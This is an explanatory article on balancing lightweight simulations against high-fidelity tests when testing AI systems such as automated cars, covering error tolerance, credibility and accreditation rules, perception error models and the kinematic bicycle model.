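# Choosing between lightweight behavioural models and high-fidelity tests when testing AI systems across their operating conditions

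## Operating conditions, test fidelity and what each test costs

An AI system that acts in the physical world has to work under many combinations of conditions. An automated car must brake in rain and in low sun, for adults and for children, at 20 km/h and at 60 km/h. Testers cannot try every combination on a real road, so they run many of their tests on lightweight models, which are fast, simplified simulations of the system and its surroundings. They keep a smaller number of high-fidelity tests, such as detailed simulations and track drives, for cases where the simplification might change the result. High-fidelity results are usually more trustworthy, but the tests are slower and come out of the same budget, so running more of them means covering fewer conditions. Most of the published measurements come from automated driving, though defence agencies, roboticists and developers of language-model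 systems face a similar choice.

The system under test is the AI system whose behaviour the testers want to learn about. Its operational space is the set of all combinations of conditions in which it must work. Regulators of automated driving use a related term, the operational design domain, for the conditions a manufacturer declares its system fit for. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley on the draft UN regulation, the declaration must cover geographic limits, the type and condition of roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. Each of these adds at least one dimension to the operational space.

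### A braking example

Suppose a car must brake for a pedestrian crossing the road. Six factors vary: the car's speed, the pedestrian's walking speed, the distance at which the pedestrian steps out, the light, the grip of the road surface, and how much of the pedestrian a parked van hides. With five levels for each factor, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Each test has a verdict of pass or fail, and the car fails if it comes within one metre of the pedestrian while still moving.

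| Test | Time per run | All 15,625 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight model | 1 second | 4.3 hours |
| Detailed simulation | 2 minutes | 22 days |
| Track test | 30 minutes | 326 days |

The example is invented and its figures are illustrative. The totals assume that tests run one at a time, around the clock. Simulations can run in parallel, so a team with 25 computers could finish the detailed ones in less than a day. Track tests are much harder to run in parallel, because each simultaneous test needs its own car, stretch of track and safety crew.

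Fifteen thousand combinations is also a small number for this kind of problem. A seventh factor with five levels would raise it to 78,125. Ten levels for each of the original six factors would raise it to a million, which would take even the lightweight model more than eleven days to run. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the possible conditions and scenarios for an autonomous system in the range of "billions to trillions", once weather, terrain, background clutter, adversaries and teammates all vary together. A billion runs at one second each would take about 32 years on one machine. A lightweight model therefore allows wide but not complete coverage, and testers still need methods for choosing which points to run.

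Real cost ratios can be much smaller than the 120 to 1 between the first two rows of the table. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated driving system on a pedestrian crossing, varying the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross. A test took about 16 seconds on average in the simple simulator and about 30 seconds in the detailed one. For a highway lane change, with a different driving system and a different pair of simulators, the averages were about 80 and 320 seconds. At the average times for the pedestrian crossing, running all 15,625 combinations of the three factors would take roughly three days in the simple simulator and five and a half in the detailed one, so the time saved is a weak reason for leaving anything out of the simulation.

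Simplifying the simulated world saves little time if the driving software is slow. The Department of Defense warns in its guidance on simulation that some decision software runs properly only in real time, and that running it faster can make the results less realistic. A team should time its own candidate simulators before assuming that the simple one is fast.

### From model-in-the-loop to live tests

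Engineers order tests by fidelity, from pure computation to a real vehicle on a real road. Most of the tests' names contain "in the loop", which refers to a closed loop in which the system's actions change what it senses next. If the car brakes late, for example, the pedestrian appears larger in the next camera frame. Replaying a fixed recording through the software doesn't provide this feedback.

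| Type of test | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing | Driving logic, computer, sensors, car, road, pedestrian |
| Software-in-the-loop | Driving software | Computer, sensors, car, road, pedestrian |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Driving software and the computer that runs it | Sensor input, car, road, pedestrian |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Driving software and a moving car | Sensor input, pedestrian, some or all of the surroundings |
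| Mixed reality | Driving software, a moving car and its sensor data | Objects added to the sensor data, such as the pedestrian |
| Live test | Everything, though a dummy may replace the pedestrian on a track | Nothing |

Lightweight models usually sit on the two lowest rungs. Some detailed simulators do too, because a photorealistic simulation with elaborate physics is still a software-in-the-loop test.

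Hardware-in-the-loop testing also tests how the embedded computer behaves. Software that responds quickly on a powerful workstation may respond late on the smaller computer in a car, and a fault in one process can spread to others. The test bench in *FaultGene* (2026) runs the driving software on real embedded hardware to expose these effects. It costs less than $5,000 by the paper's estimate, compared with more than $50,000 for a test vehicle before insurance, maintenance, calibration and safety staff.

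In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves while its driving software receives simulated sensor data. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, built such a setup with a small-scale car in an indoor laboratory. The simulator produces camera or depth images, the driving software turns them into commands, and the physical car carries out the commands. A motion-capture system tracks the car's position, and the simulator moves its virtual car to match before producing the next image. For their mixed-reality tests, the researchers simulated only the obstacles and inserted them into live images from the car's own sensors. In the braking example, this arrangement would put a virtual pedestrian in front of a real car, so the test could include real glare on the lens without putting anyone at risk.

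According to *Simulation to Reality* (2025), more realistic test setups are often more expensive, and scaled vehicles like this one avoid much of that expense but only approximate the dynamics of a full-size vehicle. Applying a result from a miniature car on a six-metre track to a full-size car also requires separate evidence.

The rungs are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) mapped 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and concluded that the usual labels do not show which components are real. For each study, they recorded six components separately: the scenario (road and environment), the other actors, perception, localisation (the car's estimate of its own position), actuation (steering, braking and the car's motion), and the control computer with its software. The 2025 laboratory experiment shows why this detail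 is useful. To keep processing delays comparable, the researchers ran the driving software on the same workstation at every level, including the real-world tests. For any question about an on-board computer, a cheap hardware bench would therefore be more faithful than the real-world drive, even though the drive is on a higher rung.

Regulators now expect evidence from tests at several levels of fidelity. In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and must show that their virtual tools meet strict credibility criteria.

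### The parts of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a model or test reproduces chosen properties of the real system and its surroundings. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide this gap by cause in their laboratory study. A perception gap arises when simulated sensors differ from real ones, and an actuation gap arises when the simulated vehicle moves differently from the physical one. Both contribute to a behaviour gap, in which the system acts differently in simulation and in reality.

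Fidelity in the braking example has at least four parts: sensing, vehicle dynamics, the behaviour of other actors, and timing. A test can be accurate in some of these but not in others. The two simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used for the pedestrian crossing differ in sensing and vehicle dynamics. The detailed one generates laser-scanner data, which the driving software must interpret to find the pedestrian, and computes the car's motion with rigid-body physics. The simple one gives the software the pedestrian's true position and moves the car with a kinematic bicycle model. This model reduces the car to one front and one rear wheel and calculates its path from speed and steering angle, without modelling tyre forces.

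If the model in the example assumes perfect knowledge of positions, the light level and the parked van do not affect the verdict unless the modeller adds a rule for them, such as a later detection time at dusk. If it also leaves out tyre forces, road grip has no effect unless the modeller sets a lower braking limit for wet roads. Without such rules, the test log could show all 15,625 combinations as completed even though three of the six factors had no effect on any result.

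A simulator can render rain in detail and still model pedestrians crudely, for example by having them cross at a constant pace when a real person would hesitate or turn back. A visible flaw, on the other hand, may be harmless. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their 2026 mapping that differences in image appearance or road markings need separate study to determine whether they change a test's verdict.

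Lightweight models and surrogate models both reduce the number of expensive runs, but they work differently. A lightweight model simulates the event one time step at a time, as the pedestrian steps out, the car brakes and the distance between them shrinks. A surrogate model is a statistical model fitted to the results of earlier tests. It predicts the outcome, such as the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, from the six factor values without simulating the event. It produces a prediction almost instantly, but it needs completed tests to learn from and gives engineers no trajectory to inspect. Defence testers also use the term "surrogate platforms", in an unrelated sense, for inexpensive physical vehicles that stand in for the real one during development.

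### Missed failures and false alarms

A lower-fidelity test can produce two kinds of error. A missed failure is a case that passes in the lower-fidelity test but fails in the higher-fidelity one. In the braking example, the lightweight model might give the car the pedestrian's exact position at dusk, when a real camera would detect the pedestrian half a second too late. A false alarm is a case that fails in the lower-fidelity test but passes in the higher-fidelity one, perhaps because the modeller assumed weaker brakes than the car has. If the higher-fidelity test is a detailed simulation, it can also be wrong, so a case that passes both tests may still fail on the road.

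False alarms waste time, because someone has to rerun the case and engineers may spend days looking for a defect that exists only in the simulator. They may even "fix" it and make the car brake too readily. Missed failures are worse, because the defect stays in the system until a later, more expensive test exposes it or the car hits a pedestrian. Sorokin and colleagues also treat missed failures as the more critical error, and their method sends a scenario to the detailed simulator whenever it predicts that the two simulators are likely to disagree.

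False alarms are also easier to find than missed failures. Suppose the lightweight model reports 300 failures among the 15,625 combinations. Rerunning all 300 in the detailed simulation takes ten hours and exposes every false alarm that this simulation can detect. The missed failures are among the other 15,325 cases, and checking all of those would take about three weeks, nearly as long as running the whole set in detail from the start. A team that reruns only the reported failures will learn nothing about the missed ones, so it also has to rerun some of the cases that passed.

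A modeller can make the lightweight model pessimistic by assuming late detection and poor grip. The model should then catch some failures it would otherwise have missed, but also raise more false alarms. That is often a good trade as long as rerunning the flagged cases remains practical. This approach works only for weaknesses the modeller has thought of.

### Why learned components need wide coverage

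Engineers have long tested machines under a few operating conditions and inferred how they would behave under the conditions in between. For example, a car's stopping distance grows smoothly with speed, so if a car with a simple rule-based braking controller stops in time at 30 and 50 km/h, it will almost certainly stop in time at 40 km/h, all else equal.

A learned component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, gives much weaker grounds for that step. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules, and it may learn something they did not intend. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical case of a vision component that triggers a stop at a certain shade of red, whatever the shape of the object. Tests with ordinary stop signs would not reveal the mistake. In the braking example, a detector might find the pedestrian in full daylight and in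 darkness but miss the same person at sunset, against a background of similar colour.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, including their sensitivity to small input changes, their very large number of parameters and the complex dependence of their output on the training data. A surrogate model, which interpolates by design, may still predict well where behaviour is smooth. But testers have to establish that smoothness with test runs, since no physical law guarantees it.

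More training data reduces the problem but does not remove it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes making samples cover all potential inputs, which it calls completeness, as distinctly harder than making each sample valid. Data on rare events are difficult to collect, and a deployed model can behave unexpectedly when conditions shift.

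The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, but the National Academies stress that each retraining produces a new version that needs its own evaluation, for as long as the system stays in use. Old results may still hold for the new version, but only retesting can show which ones do. With monthly updates, the 326-day track campaign would end with results for software ten releases out of date. The lightweight set takes 4.3 hours and could run overnight after every update.

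That advantage applies only to the parts of the system that the lightweight model includes. If the model supplies the pedestrian's true position, the detector never runs, so replacing it with a retrained one, better or worse, will leave all 15,625 verdicts unchanged.

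## Deciding how much fidelity a decision needs

How much fidelity a model needs depends on the decision it supports. A model too inaccurate for evaluating a new detector may still be accurate enough for checking a change to the braking logic. A team can therefore use the decision to work out how large an error it can accept, ideally before it builds or buys a simulator.

### From a decision to an error tolerance

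The team begins by writing down five things:

1. the decision, and what will happen under each possible answer
2. the quantity on which the decision turns
3. the threshold at which the decision changes
4. the cost of each kind of wrong answer
5. how far the decision rests on the model, given the other evidence available

The team then works out the error tolerance, which is the largest model error that would leave the decision unchanged. If the model's actual error is smaller, extra fidelity cannot change the decision. If the error is larger, or nobody knows how large it is, the team needs a better test.

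In the braking example, the decision is whether the car passes under one combination of conditions. The quantity is the clearance, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian while the car is still moving, and the threshold is 1.0 m. Suppose the team has compared the lightweight model with track tests and has good reason to believe that its predictions are never off by more than 0.5 m.

| Predicted clearance | Possible true clearance | Error the verdict can tolerate | Conclusion |
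|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 1.3 to 2.3 m | 0.8 m | Pass |
| 1.3 m | 0.8 to 1.8 m | 0.3 m | Undecided |
| 0.8 m | 0.3 to 1.3 m | just under 0.2 m | Undecided |
| 0.4 m | 0 to 0.9 m | just under 0.6 m | Fail |

For a predicted clearance *p*, a threshold *t* and a maximum error *e*, the car passes if *p* − *e* ≥ *t* and fails if *p* + *e* < *t*. If *t* is 1 m and *e* is 0.5 m, the car passes with a prediction of 1.8 m, because the true clearance is at least 1.3 m. A prediction of 1.3 m is inconclusive, because the true clearance could be as low as 0.8 m, so the decision needs a more accurate test. If that test also gives 1.3 m, the car passes only if the test's maximum error is 0.3 m or less.

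The lightweight model's result is therefore enough for every case with a predicted clearance of at least 1.5 m or less than 0.5 m. If 2,000 of the 15,625 combinations fall between those values, running them in the detailed simulation takes just under three days, compared with 22 days for the full set. Any case that is still unclear after that can be tested on the track.

A finite number of track tests cannot prove that an error never exceeds 0.5 m. In practice the limit will hold for some share of cases, such as 95%, and only across the conditions that the team compared. How large that share should be depends partly on the consequences of a wrong answer. Because a wrong pass leaves a dangerous fault in the car, the team might want a limit that holds in 99% of cases to guard against one. For a wrong fail, which leads only to a two-minute rerun, 90% may be enough.

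Errors can also be larger in one direction than the other. A model that assumes the car has perfect detection tends to overestimate clearance. If the true value can be 0.5 m below the prediction but only 0.1 m above it, the undecided range shrinks to predictions between 0.9 and 1.5 m.

Running the same model more often does not necessarily reduce its error. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from random effects, from knowledge uncertainty, which comes from missing information. More runs give a better estimate of random effects, such as variation in walking speed. But if nobody has measured how late the camera detects a pedestrian at dusk, and the model uses a guessed delay, more runs will not make that guess more accurate.

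The Department of Defense advises against validating a model on an outcome such as overall mission success, which is highly uncertain and hard to estimate from live tests. It prefers specific measures that strongly affect the outcome, such as the range at which an aircraft is detected. Clearance, unlike the yearly number of collisions avoided, is a measure of this kind, since a track team can measure it in every run.

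The team should also fix the tolerance before it sees how well the model performs. Otherwise, it can easily persuade itself that whatever error it found is acceptable. The guidebook sets out a nine-step process from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government. The first step is to define the intended use, and the fourth is to set the acceptability criteria, before estimating how much data the comparison will need.

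### Four decisions about the same car

A team working on the braking car will use simulation for several purposes during development, and an error that is harmless for one can make the simulation unsuitable for another.

| Decision | What the model has to get right | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning live tests | Which conditions are harder than others | The exact clearance |
| Choosing between two software versions | The difference between the versions | Anything that affects both equally |
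| Finding faults to repair | How the fault arises | How often it occurs |
| Approving release | The absolute failure rate | Only what cannot move the rate across the limit |

**Planning live tests.** The final judgement will come from the track tests, so the model only has to identify informative conditions to test. It can overstate every clearance by half a metre and still do this well if it ranks the conditions in roughly the right order, which roboticists measure as rank agreement. But it must include every factor that the team wants to choose between. If light has no effect in the model, its results give no reason to book a track session at dusk. For autonomous military systems, the Department of Defense suggests simulating how much each possible live test would add to knowledge of the system's performance, then choosing the most resource-efficient programme. A mistake at this stage usually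 wastes a track session, but it can also leave a dangerous condition without any live test, so it is worth reserving a few sessions for conditions that the model rates as easy.

**Choosing between two versions.** A model can rank two versions correctly even when its predictions are wrong, provided the error is the same for both. Suppose the true clearance is 1.1 m with version A and 0.8 m with version B, and the model adds 0.4 m to both. It predicts 1.5 m and 1.2 m. The difference is still 0.3 m, so the team correctly prefers A.

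The cancellation works when comparing the versions' clearances, but not when comparing their pass/fail verdicts. Both predictions are above 1.0 m, so comparing pass counts would show no difference between the versions, although B really fails. Nor does the comparison establish that A is safe enough to release.

An error also stops cancelling when the two versions differ in something the model leaves out. If version B brakes harder and the model doesn't include tyre forces, the simulated car will gain clearance on a wet road, where a real car would slide and lose it. Before relying on a comparison, the team should check whether the software change affects anything the model simplifies.

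**Finding faults to repair.** An engineer looking for faults needs failures that happen for a real reason. One reproducible failure may be enough to expose a coding error, whether it would occur once in a hundred crossings or once in a million. The model needs high fidelity in the suspect part of the system but can be crude elsewhere. To find an error in the braking logic, the engineer can use a simple road model and perfect pedestrian positions. Finding detector errors requires the real detector and realistic images, and finding timing faults requires the car's own computer. False alarms are tolerable as long as engineers confirm each failure before changing the software.

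**Approving a release** depends on the absolute failure rate, and a small share of missed failures can overturn the decision. Suppose the limit is one failure per 1,000 crossings and the lightweight model predicts 0.5. If one in every 1,000 simulated passes would really be a failure, the true rate is about 1.5 per 1,000, which is over the limit. A model whose passes are right 99.9% of the time is not accurate enough here. It can miss at most about 0.5 failures per 1,000 crossings, and showing that it misses no more than that takes a large amount of higher-fidelity evidence.

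A release decision also needs to account for how often each combination of conditions occurs on real roads. The grid weights all 15,625 combinations equally, but a dry afternoon is much more common than heavy rain at dusk with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. The share of failures on the grid therefore can't be read as a failure rate for the road, even if every verdict is accurate.

### Model risk, accreditation and credibility rules

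The error tolerance sets how large the model's error can be for a given decision. The team still has to decide how much evidence it needs that the error is within that limit. Several official frameworks address this, and most of them base the amount of evidence on what is at stake.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers developed one of these frameworks, the standard V&V 40, for physics-based models of medical devices. Its main concepts reappear in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on AI models that produce evidence about drugs. The draft has seven steps, in which a company defines the question, defines the model's role in answering it (the "context of use"), assesses the model risk, plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the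 results and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to all the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm that could follow from a wrong decision. The FDA illustrates the ratings with two invented cases:

- A company wants to use an AI model to decide which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. The model alone makes the choice, so its influence is high. The consequence of a mistake is also high, which makes the model risk high.
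- A manufacturer wants to use an AI system to check the fill level of medicine vials from images. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

The company rates decision consequence independently of how it uses the model. For the braking car, adding track tests reduces the simulator's influence on a release decision, but a wrong release would be just as serious. The simulator has much less influence on the release when it only helps to plan the track tests.

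The ratings depend on expert judgement and do not produce a number in metres. The FDA expects stricter performance criteria and more detailed documentation for high-risk models than for low-risk ones. For the braking team, the margin between 1.8 m and 1.0 m would still set the tolerable error, and the model risk would determine how thoroughly the team has to show that the error stays within the 0.5 m limit. The comparison is inexact because the FDA's draft concerns AI models that supply evidence, whereas here the simulator supplies the evidence and the AI system is being tested.

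The draft is not binding. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still treated it as a draft in February 2026. A month earlier, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency had issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, including a risk-based approach (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that high-level staff turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain.

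The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines accreditation as official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Users must state the class of problem, how they will apply the model and what kind of output they will take from it. The policy's examples of problem classes are fielding decisions and trade-off studies, which roughly match release approval and the choice between versions. Checking should be proportionate to the decision's importance and risk.

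Accreditation therefore does not carry over automatically from one use to another. According to the Department of Defense, some military services can accredit a widely used model for a whole class of applications, but a programme that uses it for testing must still accredit it for its own specific use. The programme can typically build on the earlier work and concentrate on what has changed. The department also describes Model Validation Levels, which score a model against its referent (the trusted data used for comparison), but the accrediting authority must still make the accreditation decision.

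The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) extends these rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It treats simulation as a complement to live data. For test environments that mix live and simulated elements, it focuses checks on how faithfully they represent the system's performance and surroundings. The manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the department considers their test procedures immature.

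Vehicle regulators take a similar approach to virtual tests. The UN regulations of June 2026 require track and road tests alongside credible virtual tools. In the FDA's terms, these physical tests limit the influence of the simulation. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, introduced a credibility assessment that covers a virtual toolchain's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Fitness for purpose includes the match between the tools and the operational design domain, so a simulator accurate in daylight could be unsuitable for a car that the manufacturer declares fit for night driving.

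### When the operating conditions change

A model can become inadequate when the operating conditions widen, even if neither the model nor the system under test changes. *Virtual Validation of an Automated Lane-Keeping System* (2021), by researchers in Graz, Austria, demonstrates this with a system that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from traffic ahead on motorways, at up to 60 km/h. The study first considered ordinary motorway driving, then added construction zones, where the lane shifts sideways and the car has to make something close to a lane change.

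The researchers compared two models of the car's motion, keeping the driving software and sensor models the same. The simpler was a single-track model, which is a bicycle model with tyre behaviour added. The more detailed was a commercial multibody model, which represents the car as many connected moving parts.

In the ordinary motorway scenario, a vehicle ahead changed lane and revealed another. The two models produced very similar steering and lane position, and slightly different speeds. The researchers judged the single-track model suitable for these conditions. In the construction zone, the steering commands diverged much more, although the cars' distances from the lane centre differed by at most 10 cm. The researchers concluded that the single-track model was no longer suitable.

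The difference in position is small partly because the closed-loop controller keeps correcting the car's path, which compensates for differences in how the vehicle models respond. The software also adjusted the car's speed in the construction zone, and the researchers expected a much larger difference in position without that adjustment. Engineers who compared only the cars' positions could easily conclude that the two models were interchangeable, but the positions could differ much more after a change to the speed logic.

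The study ran one scenario for each set of conditions and included no real vehicle, so it cannot show how close either model came to reality. It also set no error tolerance in advance. A 10 cm error could change a verdict about leaving the lane if the simulated car stayed 5 cm inside the lane marking, but not if it stayed 40 cm inside. For a decision about the load on the steering system, the difference in steering would matter even if the models agreed perfectly on position. The study gives firmer evidence that extending the operating conditions made the choice of vehicle model matter, which is a reason to repeat the tolerance calculation whenever a manufacturer extends those conditions.

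*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners, from nine companies in six countries, about testing automated driving systems. It concludes that the participants also saw simulation fidelity as dependent on purpose. A simulator that is adequate for planning or control may be unsuitable for perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. One participant described models that behave differently after engineers convert and optimise them for a vehicle's limited computer.

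The tolerance procedure needs a threshold, and the interview participants sometimes had trouble setting one. They had requirements and coverage measures for individual stages of testing, but some also relied on engineering experience when the boundary was unclear. They found it difficult to define "safe enough" for release. Without an agreed failure rate, nobody can calculate how much error a release decision can tolerate. Song and colleagues concluded that practitioners still need methods for determining when a simulator is fit for a particular testing claim. Nine interviews, seven of them with people the researchers already knew or had met through earlier industry work, are a small basis for generalising about the industry. But they show that practitioners in several companies choose fidelity to suit the purpose of a test, even if they lack a standard way to do so.

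### The case for high fidelity by default

The procedure depends on knowing how wrong the model can be, and errors from omitted effects are the hardest to anticipate. Suppose the team checked only in daylight that the model's error stays within 0.5 m. At sunset the camera detects the pedestrian one second late, a delay the model omits, and at 36 km/h the car travels ten metres further before it brakes. That is twenty times the supposed maximum error, so the team could not rely on a predicted clearance of 1.8 m, and the lightweight results would not reveal the problem.

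The main argument for using high fidelity by default is that, if nobody knows beforehand which details will matter, it seems safer to keep as many as possible. Interview participants gave this some support by noting that simplified representations can leave out objects or effects that become important in real operation. The argument is especially persuasive for learned components.

Detailed simulators also leave things out. The same practitioners said that materials, reflections and deformation remain difficult to reproduce even with newer rendering techniques. A detailed model also needs detailed data, and the Department of Defense warns that a shortage of such data can make simulation results less valid. Sometimes the extra detail has no effect on the test. The Graz researchers used a 3D simulation of a real motorway, but their sensor models worked from lists of objects and lane positions.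 They said the virtual environment was much more detailed than the task required.

High fidelity also reduces coverage, and the unexpected failure may occur in conditions the team leaves untested. The right default therefore depends partly on how many times more resources a high-fidelity test needs than a simple one. A team has little reason to start with the simple simulator when the ratio is about two to one, as in Sorokin and colleagues' pedestrian crossing, but a strong reason when it is 120 to 1.

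A sensible compromise is to use the lightweight model widely and check some of the cases where its result appears clear. The braking team could randomly choose 100 cases with a predicted clearance of at least 1.5 m and run them in the detailed simulation, which would take three hours and twenty minutes. A single failure would show that the 0.5 m limit does not hold everywhere. A clean result would make common errors less likely, but it would give little evidence about rare errors or effects missing from both simulators.

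The Department of Defense recommends high-fidelity simulation for autonomous systems, to reproduce complex operational scenarios accurately. In the same guidebook, it advises testers to identify the key questions, start with simplified models and refine them step by step. These recommendations are compatible if the team first uses simple models to explore the conditions and find the difficult questions, then uses detailed models to answer the questions that remain. The team can stop adding detail when the model's error is smaller than the margin in nearly every case that matters, or when so few undecided cases are left that it is cheaper to run them on the track.

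## Building a lightweight model and covering the operating conditions

A team builds a lightweight model by replacing slow parts of the full system with fast approximations. Each replacement means some kinds of failure can't appear in any run, so those failures are worth listing before the team plans any tests.

| Part of the full system | Lightweight replacement | Failures that can no longer appear |
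|---|---|---|
| Sensors and object detector | True positions of all objects | Late, missed and false detections, wrong positions |
| Sensors and object detector | Statistical model of perception errors | Any kind of error the model does not generate, often false detections |
| Tyres, suspension and engine | Kinematic bicycle model | Skidding, running wide in a bend, rolling over |
| Steering and brake control | Car moves exactly as planned | Drifting off the planned path, slow brakes |
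| Other road users | Fixed paths or simple rules | Collisions that depend on hesitation or mistakes |
| On-board computer | Simulated clock that waits for the software | Decisions that arrive too late |

### Replacing the sensors

Cameras are demanding to simulate because the images must be realistic. Object detectors are usually trained on real images, as Turlej (2023) explains in *Real-Time Generation of Safe Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, so a simulation needs detailed 3D models, textures and weather for them to perform as they would on the road.

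The simplest substitute gives the driving software the true position of every object. This removes all four kinds of error that Turlej's sensor models reproduce: objects out of range or out of sight, missed objects, false objects, and wrong estimates of an object's position or motion.

A perception error model puts some of these errors back without simulating a sensor. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define it as a function that takes the true list of objects and returns the list the car would have perceived. Their version divides the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, with four levels of visibility in each cell. For every object, at every time step, the model:

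1. looks up the object's cell and visibility level
2. draws at random whether the car detects the object, with a probability that depends on whether the car detected it one step earlier
3. draws an error in distance and angle from a normal distribution, if the car detects the object.

Each combination of cell and visibility needs seven numbers. The researchers estimated them by running the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on recorded drives in Boston and Singapore and comparing its output with the annotated true positions.

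The memory in the second step strongly affects how often the model produces long runs of missed detections, even when the average detection rate stays the same. Suppose a car's detector runs at ten frames per second and misses a pedestrian in half of all frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that a given one-second stretch contains no detection is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If instead each state, detected or missed, has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the chance is 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%.

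Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, simulated a junction in Singapore where 3% of the vehicles were automated and shared their laser-scanner detections with the traffic lights. With perfect detection, the average delay was 58 seconds per vehicle. Random misses at realistic rates for each distance raised it to 64 seconds. A learned model that accounts for vehicles blocking the view raised it to 77 seconds, although it missed about as many vehicles on average as the random model. A lorry in front of an automated car hides the same stretch of road for a long time, and the traffic lights then give the hidden queue too little green time.

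The junction experiment had no real detector to compare against, so it shows only that the choice of error model changes the result. A second experiment, in which Zhu and Feng reconstructed vehicle paths on a simulated motorway, did include one. Their learned model gave almost the same position error as the real detector. Assuming random misses underestimated that error by about 10%, and assuming perfect detection underestimated it by 14%.

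An error model also has to include the right kinds of error. Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, using a scenario in which the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a parked car. With the real detector, the automated car saw the parked car late and braked at full force. When the researchers replaced the detector's output with true positions and speeds plus random noise, but no missed detections, braking peaked at 38% of full force, so the test no longer showed the emergency stop.

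In a jaywalking test by Piazzoni and colleagues, a car with only a camera came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99% of runs, while a car with a laser scanner never did. The two set-ups detected the pedestrian about equally often, but the camera's position errors were so large that the driving software failed to predict the collision. A model that included only missed detections would not have shown this failure.

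In a larger test on varied routes, Sadeghi and colleagues counted 60 vehicle collisions with the real detector, 63 with a learned error model and 23 with true positions. In the parked-car test, the learned model cut the time per frame from 1.64 to 0.09 seconds. Both the detector and the model ran on a CPU in that test. Detectors usually run much faster on a GPU, so the speedup may be smaller there.

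The car still completed more of its routes with the learned model, averaging 94% against 82% with the real detector. This was partly because the real detector sometimes misclassified street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the planner. The learned model can't produce such errors because it only drops or shifts objects from a list of real ones. Zhu and Feng's model has the same limitation, which they justify by saying that false detections are comparatively rare. However, their real-world data averaged 2.65 false detections per frame against 3.30 missed vehicles. A team that worries about needless braking should therefore inject false detections as a separate input.

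*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) reports an argument that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the error distribution is right. The experiments support this for testing planners, as long as the distribution reflects how long errors last and which kinds occur. Where no suitable recordings exist, a team can build a rough error model from engineering knowledge. Running every scenario both with and without the injected errors, as *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) does, is a useful check because any failure that occurs only with the errors comes from perception.

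### Simplifying the car

Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, give the equations of the kinematic bicycle model, in which a dot means "rate of change":

- ẋ = *v* cos(ψ + β)
- ẏ = *v* sin(ψ + β)
- ψ̇ = (*v* / *l*ᵣ) sin β
- v̇ = *a*
- δ̇ = ω
- β = arctan[tan δ × *l*ᵣ / (*l*₁ + *l*ᵣ)]

Here *x* and *y* are the coordinates of the car's centre of gravity, ψ is the direction the car points, *v* is its speed and δ is the angle of the front wheel. β is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of gravity is moving. *l*₁ and *l*ᵣ are the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. The driving software supplies the acceleration *a* and the steering rate ω. At each time step, the simulator multiplies each rate of change by the length of the step and adds the result to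 the current value.

If both lengths are 1.35 m and the front wheel is at 5 degrees, the modelled car turns by about 19 degrees per second at 36 km/h, on a circle with a radius of 31 m. Its sideways acceleration is 0.33 *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A real car would manage that easily on a dry road. At 60 km/h the model follows the same circle, because the radius doesn't depend on speed, but the sideways acceleration rises to 0.92 *g*. A real car would be near the limit of its grip on a dry road and would slide off a wet one.

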